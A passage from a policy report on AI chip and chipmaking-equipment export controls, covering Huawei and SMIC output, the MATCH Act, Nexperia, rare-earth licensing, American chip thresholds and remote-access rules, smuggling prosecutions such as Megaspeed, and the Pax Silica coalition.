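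The United States applied a version of the rule to Huawei in 2020. TSMC made Huawei's chips in Taiwan but used American machines and software, so it stopped supplying Huawei that September.

In December 2024 the United States extended the rule to foreign chip-making machines that contain any American-origin chips. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that "American-origin" includes any chip made with American machines, which is in effect every chip. A toolmaker therefore cannot escape the rule by removing American parts, as it might under an ordinary export control.

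The rule has worked partly as a threat. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies the United States might use it if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. Less than two months later, the Dutch government took over the licensing of the two older ASML models. The December rule exempted machines exported from the Netherlands and Japan, but not those from South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore.

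In return for imposing their own controls, the Dutch and Japanese governments kept the power to decide on individual licences, and their toolmakers kept the income from servicing machines in China. ChinaTalk reports that this servicing brings in up to a quarter of some companies' revenue. CoCom's members had resented a similar American claim of authority over resold goods, but the 2024 exemption let allies avoid such a claim by writing their own rules.

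### What SMIC and Huawei make now

The policy failed by its stated threshold within a year. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made using DUV machines and multipatterning. The chip was made on a 7-nanometre-class process, well past the 16-nanometre threshold.

Making such chips in quantity has proved much harder. SemiAnalysis says SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processes have poor yields (the share of chips that work), partly because AI chips are so large. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade.

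Chip size matters because a single defect can ruin a chip. In a simple model, if defects fall at random with density D, the yield of a chip of area A is

yield = e^(−D × A)

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses processor dies of roughly 6.65 square centimetres, while those in its successor, the Ascend 950, are roughly 4 square centimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to raise the yield, the share that work, because the new chip depends much more on SMIC, whereas many of the older dies reportedly came from TSMC. With an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 26 per cent for the larger size and 45 per cent for the smaller.

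Epoch AI compares total output in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip's rated processing speed into a number of Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power in total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, that figure reaches only 6 per cent. The comparison uses the chips' rated performance, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the practical gap wider.

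Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. One teardown of the Ascend 910C found processor pieces from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts this year. Half of the 1.5 million chips are a version without high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its compute output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

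The shortage affects Chinese AI companies. According to TechNode (2026), the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 of these chips in total this year. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run models and has no current plans to train models on them.

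Huawei's data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate comes from Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which gives a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that interval is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. The paper estimates Horinger's power capacity from the cooling units visible in satellite images, treats blurred fan blades and water vapour as signs that a building was running, and uses Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips were probably inside.

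Horinger is a fair example of China's largest sites, since Cottier and Bye found only two likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Almost all its current chips are Ascend 910Cs, so much of their silicon probably came from Taiwan. The gap is smaller at the national level. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States.

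### Did the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls are working and should remain. It says Chinese demand for compute is growing exponentially, so the shortage will get worse even as Huawei makes more chips. Epoch AI's forecasts mostly support this. They also suggest that the equipment rules are now limiting China's production of memory as well as processors, because its memory makers need many of the same machines.

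Critics reply that the controls gave China a reason to build what it used to buy. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A Huawei executive claims that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American curbs (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). Both men have an interest in these conclusions, and Epoch AI's figures contradict the executive's claim. But ChinaTalk, which is fairly sympathetic to the controls, judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, and SemiAnalysis expects Huawei's own factories to add materially to Chinese output.

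China's substitution of domestic for foreign tools has gone furthest in etching and deposition, where American companies were strong and had to leave advanced Chinese factories first, and least far in lithography. In early 2023 CSIS put China's leading lithography company more than fifteen years behind ASML and its Japanese competitors, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made advanced machines until after 2030. China was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency before 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of the substitution. But they did remove the main commercial reason to avoid Chinese tools, the availability of better foreign ones.

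The value of the extra time is harder to judge. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but level with China in AI models. If they are right, a large lead in chips has not yet produced a comparable lead in the models built with them.

### The MATCH Act and ASML's older machines

American rules on chips and chip-making equipment have not been substantively updated since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk, and Congress has tried to fill the gap. The MATCH Act, as introduced in April 2026, would have banned the sale of DUV lithography machines anywhere in China, named five Chinese companies as restricted, and given allies 150 days to adopt matching controls (Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*).

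The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered in committee, sets out how the 240-day deadline would work. Within 90 days, American agencies would list the Chinese factories that make advanced chips and the equipment that China cannot make in comparable quality and volume. Diplomats would immediately start asking allies for matching controls. At the deadline, the agencies would have to certify that every allied supplier had complied. If one had not, the Commerce Department could wait up to 60 more days before extending American controls, provided that the ally was taking concrete steps.

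The United States could lift its controls for an ally that later adopted them itself, and would reimpose them if the ally weakened its rules. The text would write the 2024 bargain into law with a deadline. The law would expire after five years.

Its most important provision concerns servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron may still maintain machines in advanced Chinese factories, including models that they could no longer sell there. ChinaTalk cites experts who think such machines would stop working within a year without this servicing, but it doubts this because most of the engineers are Chinese, live in China and could do the same work for a new employer. Parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine needs a new laser from time to time, and the main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton, though a Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply them instead. Nobody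 knows how long the machines would last, but a servicing ban would probably hurt China most in lithography, where it has no comparable machines to install instead.

The Dutch foreign ministry calls such reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. The Dutch have a precedent for resisting. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. West European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers the comparison weak, because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, while the MATCH Act threatens the sales of a few companies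 and follows years of negotiation.

The bill gained support in late 2026 amid a controversy over the possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Senator Ruben Gallego still considered it too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, arranged talks in Washington to try to stop the bill. On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a softened version of the MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes a former White House official, Chris McGuire, as saying that the softened version would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that China is currently allowed to buy.

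### Nexperia and rare earths

The Dutch government had already learned how China could retaliate. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use by the billion. The United States put Wingtech on its export blacklist in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which would have included Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block Nexperia's decisions, citing fears that Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

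On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70 per cent of its chips at Dongguan, in southern China, so European and Japanese carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico. China began granting exemptions in November, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. The head office and the Dongguan plant continued to argue over wafers and payments.

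None of this involved advanced technology. Other companies can make Nexperia's chips, but carmakers need months to approve a new supplier. As a result, packaging cheap chips was as effective a choke point as lithography for a few weeks.

Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, gave China broader leverage. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them in response to American tariffs, and some car factories stopped work within weeks. On 9 October it announced licence requirements for five more, along with a rule closely modelled on American practice. A foreign company would need China's permission to export goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Chinese officials would review applications case by case if the rare earths were for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or the machines that produce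 them. ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets, so the company could have needed a Chinese licence to ship a machine to Taiwan.

CSIS had noted that China laid the legal groundwork for this by passing at least five economic security laws between 2020 and early 2025. China can now apply export controls to a single country and to goods outside its borders.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with its rule on half-owned companies. The April licences stayed in force. When American lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add the MATCH Act and two other chip measures to the defence bill, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

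## American export rules for AI chips

A chip-making machine needs its maker's support long after delivery, but the buyer of an AI chip can resell it or rent it out without the maker's help. American rules on finished chips began in 2022 with a licence requirement for selling chips above a set performance level to China. Most changes since then have concerned where the chips go after the sale and who uses them.

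### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The rules of 7 October 2022 classified chips by two measurements. The first was total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each value the chip works on. Chips process short values faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length makes the speeds roughly comparable. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The second measurement was the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

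A chip needed a licence for China only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and an exchange rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 met both limits, and within weeks Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same TPP but an exchange rate of 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later altered the faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024.

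The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole a year after the first rules. The bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, dropped the exchange rate and added a second figure:

performance density = TPP / area of the processor in square millimetres

Without the density threshold, a company could have sold small, efficient chips that each stayed under the performance limit, and the buyer could have joined them together. From 17 November 2023, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling China somewhat weaker chips, those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least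 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under all of these limits. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Exchange rate (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Free until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
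| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The H20 is better at running a finished model than its TPP suggests. To produce text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and the H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. TPP leaves out memory speed, a weakness it shares with MTOPS, the measure of computer speed in the 1990s. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 after all.

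### The AI Diffusion Rule

The 2023 rules also required licences for exports to dozens of other countries from which chips might reach China. Officials then had to review exports to large data centres in those countries one shipment at a time. In October 2024 the bureau offered an alternative (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A foreign data-centre company that passed a review could receive chips under a single general authorisation, but its government first had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure".

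Three months later, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended licensing to the whole world. It also introduced a control on the weights of some AI models, but the government has since withdrawn that control. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the framework's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to companies and countries that accepted security conditions. In practice, a buyer's access depended first on which of three groups its country belonged to.

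| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland | 790 million TPP per country for 2025–2027 |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Iran, Russia | Refusal by default |

Each country in the middle group had an allowance equivalent to about 50,000 H100s over three years. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year (26.9 million TPP) did not count towards it. A government could double its country's allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security, and a company that met the security standards could accumulate the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. The large cloud companies could also qualify for a general authorisation, but had to keep at least 75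 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country of the middle group.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also makes sales depend on promises from the buyer's government. But its full-scope safeguards rule is the same for every state without nuclear weapons, except India, and doesn't limit how many reactors a state that meets it can buy. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries by name, with no published standard for joining the allied group. Poland and Switzerland were left out of that group, although both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and help write its rules. The United States also made no commitments in return like the NPT's promises on peaceful technology and disarmament, and it could change the lists and allowances by itself.

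Partner countries objected mainly to the group they were placed in. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group, so the rule divided a single market in which goods normally move freely. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule also capped an industry that governments in the middle group had only begun to plan for, and a company could avoid the cap only by satisfying American officials.

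Chip companies warned that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. That was a reasonable long-term worry, but Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia at the time and still makes far too few chips to do so.

The rule took effect in January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The bureau said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised a replacement but did not say what the replacement would contain.

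Leaving the AI Diffusion Rule on the books but unenforced created doubt about an older requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain, and exporters began asking whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not confirm that it still applied until 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). For about a year before that, a seller could claim to be unsure whether it needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

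### Licensed sales to China

The Trump administration also reopened direct sales. In the summer of 2025 it agreed to license the H20 again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. That December the president said Nvidia could sell China the H200 and the American government would take 25 per cent. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials began to judge each application on its merits instead of refusing licences by default. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the 2022 threshold for requiring a licence.

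Under the rule printed in the Federal Register, the exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. The buyer must screen its customers so that nobody on a prohibited list uses the chips remotely. Every shipment must be independently tested in the United States before it leaves. China and Macau together may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers have received for use in the United States.

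That last condition can still allow large sales. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s inside the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. Those chips would equal 500,000 H100s in rated speed, more than half of the computing power Epoch AI expects from Huawei's output in 2026.

Officials defended the sales by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and take customers from Huawei. But each licensed H200 also eases the shortage that the equipment controls help maintain. The nuclear suppliers made a similar choice when they waived their rule for India.

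### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use a restricted chip without importing it. The bureau had issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a cloud service was not an export, because no controlled goods or software crossed a border. It confirmed this view in 2014, long before anyone trained large language models. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that foreign data centres could therefore rent computing power to customers who were barred from receiving the chips. For example, a Shanghai company that was not allowed to buy H100s could train a model on thousands of them in Malaysia.

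Renting gives the supplier one advantage over selling, because the supplier can cut off a customer's access to a data centre, but nobody can recall a chip that has reached China. The supplier can use that power only if it knows who the customer is and has a duty to act.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates such a duty. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means that it applied at once and the public may comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027. (The text refers throughout to "super intelligence", because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use.)

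The rule regulates the movement of chips according to what the data centre will do with them, without redefining cloud computing as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of the more than twenty countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the licence requirement just by not asking.

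"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the sum is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, owns 1,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. It provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. If it raises the contract to 800 chips, it provides about 12.7 million and needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. The rule treats the change of use as a transfer, and the data centre's owner or operator must apply for the licence. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is 333 chips.

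The bureau counts the capacity of several data centres together if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This deals with the clustering that defeated the computer controls of the 1990s. On this reading, though, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run copies of a finished model at every site.

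The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is low by the standards of the largest AI companies. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has more than a hundred times as much capacity. But the limit still allows enough computing power to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. The H800 and the H100 have the same TPP, so the 758 H100s that fit under the limit could repeat the run in about five months at the same efficiency. If developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing power, they will be able to train better models each year under the same limit.

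Officials will judge licence applications case by case. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt because the bureau does not regard them as the same kind of threat. Morrison Foerster also say that some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, so operators may dispute their obligations for the period before the rule.

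### The five countries

A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever their customers are. The bureau considers that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips delivered there may be sent on to China. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one.

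The Commerce Secretary may add other countries. The bureau also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it lists possible responses, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and blacklisting the companies involved. This is closer to the Battle Act's threat to cut off aid than to the nuclear suppliers' rules, under which a buyer knows in advance what it must do to receive the goods.

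The rule also tightens the checks on chip factories abroad. A contract manufacturer must presume that a sufficiently advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, and it has fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer comes from a country to which exports need a licence. Huawei reportedly obtained processor dies from TSMC through another Chinese designer, so the customer's identity matters at the factory as well as at the data centre. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

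The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The new controls have no national allowances and cover far fewer countries, so most of the European governments that complained in 2025 now have less reason to. The five countries named are worse off in one respect. The old rule let a Malaysian company buy about 1,700 H100s a year outside the national allowance, and it set out how the government could raise that allowance. The new controls set no standard by which a country can leave the list.

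China called the controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). American policy may not be settled. On 20 November President Trump said that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", which goes far beyond a licensing rule, and added that he had not yet briefed his officials. Senators had also asked the Commerce Department to deal with the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which export rules do not easily reach because a sale inside the United States is not an export.

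### Smuggling and Megaspeed

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers have to extrapolate from the deals that came to light, and a few large undiscovered deals would change the estimate greatly.

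Prosecutions reveal more about how chips are smuggled than about how many are. In a Texas case that became public in December 2025, prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Earlier that year, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that had gone on to Malaysia.

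The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American officials suspect that it also passed the chips themselves to China. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder and an employee of the server maker Super Micro, along with an outside broker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced an expanded indictment on 8 December. The new indictment adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, and alleges that some of the diversion was for Megaspeed and its customers.

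Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchases, helped arrange shipment to China and placed orders through his own companies to hide the real buyers. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that in one transaction the Super Micro co-founder allegedly told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and send them to Megaspeed. Some contained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The Khan network's customers also bought through intermediaries in friendly countries, but they had to assemble thousands of parts into a working plant, whereas an AI server is ready to use when it arrives.

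Shao faces up to 30 years in prison, far more than the Toshiba Machine executives received. But the Justice Department describes him and the Super Micro employee as fugitives (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and the broker signed a plea agreement in September. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who used to lead Megaspeed. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law, and it has not charged Alice Huang.

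The case moved slowly. The Commerce Department's investigation began in 2024, according to a government statement in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026). The department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion.

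The agency's small size is part of the explanation. The bureau had about $191 million for fiscal year 2025, less than a thirteenth of the value of the servers in this case. It must license and police every kind of dual-use export, and at that time it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its officers also need the host government's cooperation to inspect a data centre, whereas the IAEA's inspectors have a standing right to visit declared nuclear sites.

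Politics may also have slowed the case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The bureau then announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau will still have to enforce the rule, and the new licences and monthly reports will add to its work. The Senate is considering a bill that would also have the Commerce Department track individual chips.

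China can now also obtain good American chips legally. EconoTimes, citing American records, has reported approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China. Approved chips may never ship, but the figure is about six times the think tank's median estimate for a year of smuggling.

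## Pax Silica and the talks between the United States and China

American export rules apply to foreign companies whether or not their governments agree. Since 2022 the United States has also tried to organise the countries that make AI hardware into a group that cooperates voluntarily.

### The Chip 4 proposal

In 2022 the United States proposed coordinating chip supply chains with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, a group that became known as Chip 4. Their strengths were complementary, with American companies leading in chip design, Japanese companies in many chipmaking machines and materials, South Korean companies in memory, and Taiwan's TSMC in manufacturing. But the four coordinated little policy and never built an institution. According to an article in Taiwan News, this was because of political tensions among the members and pressure from China.

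Japan had restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, and kept the restrictions until March 2023. South Korea sent more than half of its chip exports to mainland China and Hong Kong, and Samsung and SK Hynix had large memory factories on the mainland. Neither Japan nor South Korea has diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so a formal body that included Taiwan would have invited Chinese retaliation. Chip 4 also left out the Netherlands, so it could not settle anything about lithography. The United States reached its January 2023 agreement on chipmaking machines with the Netherlands and Japan, without Taiwan or South Korea.

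### Who belongs to Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched the Pax Silica group in December 2025. It covers the whole supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. The Tribune reported that a State Department spokesperson at the launch described the group as a way to coordinate with partners and said it was "not about isolating others".

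*Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, had guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

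Other accounts of the launch differ on the signatories. In *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, an analysis for the think tank ORF America, Bean counts the Netherlands as one. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* gives eleven signatories, which may include countries that joined later. Helberg told the Hudson Institute in January 2026 that Qatar and the Emirates had joined two weeks earlier, which fits the lower count.

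India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, found the speed surprising because India had not attended the launch and commentators in India had worried about a missed opportunity. The Philippines followed in April. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties at a second summit in Washington on 25 June, whereas MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten, based on the State Department's list. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature the same day.

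Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan in the group after that summit. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a joint statement with the United States in January 2026, but the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes that it is not a signatory. If ITIF's figure for August excludes Taiwan and includes the EU, it matches Bean's.

| Date | Text | Signatories |
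|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | 7 |
| June 2026 | AI Opportunity Statement | 35 |
| August 2026 | Pax Silica Declaration | 25 |
| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | 10 |

The AI Opportunity Statement is a separate, looser text, open to countries outside Pax Silica. Its signatories favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex. The statement is almost the reverse of a non-proliferation pledge, because countries without nuclear weapons join the NPT by promising not to acquire them, while the statement's 35 signatories promised to help AI spread among themselves and to regulate it lightly. Pax Silica as a whole concerns who supplies AI and who depends on whom, and it sets no limit on what its members may build.

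### What members must do and what they gain

The declaration, which Japan's government published with its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), contains very few commitments. The signatories "recognize", "encourage", "support" and "seek". They understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their own national rules on sensitive technology, and they intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. By comparison, each party to the NPT "undertakes" to do or not do particular things. The Pax Silica text has no deadlines, inspections or penalties. It does not mention China, but its passages on overcapacity, dumping and excessive dependence are almost certainly about China.

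Members can expect some benefits in return, because they promise to "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the full range of AI technology. This promise resembles Article IV of the NPT but is weaker. The declaration does not exempt members from American chip licensing. Singapore was a founding signatory, yet the chip rule of November 2026 listed it among five countries with a high risk of diversion.

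The more concrete benefits are investment and faster trade. In March 2026 Helberg announced an investor consortium, and Bean describes a proposed fund that would draw on Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirates' Mubadala. The State Department has planned a 16.2-square-kilometre industrial zone in New Clark City in the Philippines, the coalition's first infrastructure project, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

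The National (2026) reported that Helberg also presented a system at the June summit to speed up shipments of AI goods between trusted partners through pre-approved processing, cargo verification and AI risk assessment. A pilot called Pax Pass will begin in Panama, and its second phase is to include India and Indonesia, though Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica. Bean notes that real-time cargo data could also help officials enforce export controls. The system is the closest thing the coalition has to verification, and it could help against smugglers who relabel servers and send them through front companies. It would not show who uses a chip after delivery, which is the problem the November rule is meant to address.

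The funding is modest so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) puts the Panama project at $50 million and a proposed fund at $250 million, and questions how the United States will finance and monitor either. The Panama figure is about a quarter of the yearly budget of the US bureau that enforces export controls, so it would be a large sum for enforcement if Congress provided it. But it is a small inducement for two dozen governments, and far less than the aid that initially held CoCom together.

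### The draft letter

The declaration did not bar members from joining other groups. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, joined Pax Silica in June 2026, the first country in Central Asia to do so. It also joined a rival Chinese organisation and is the only country known to belong to both.

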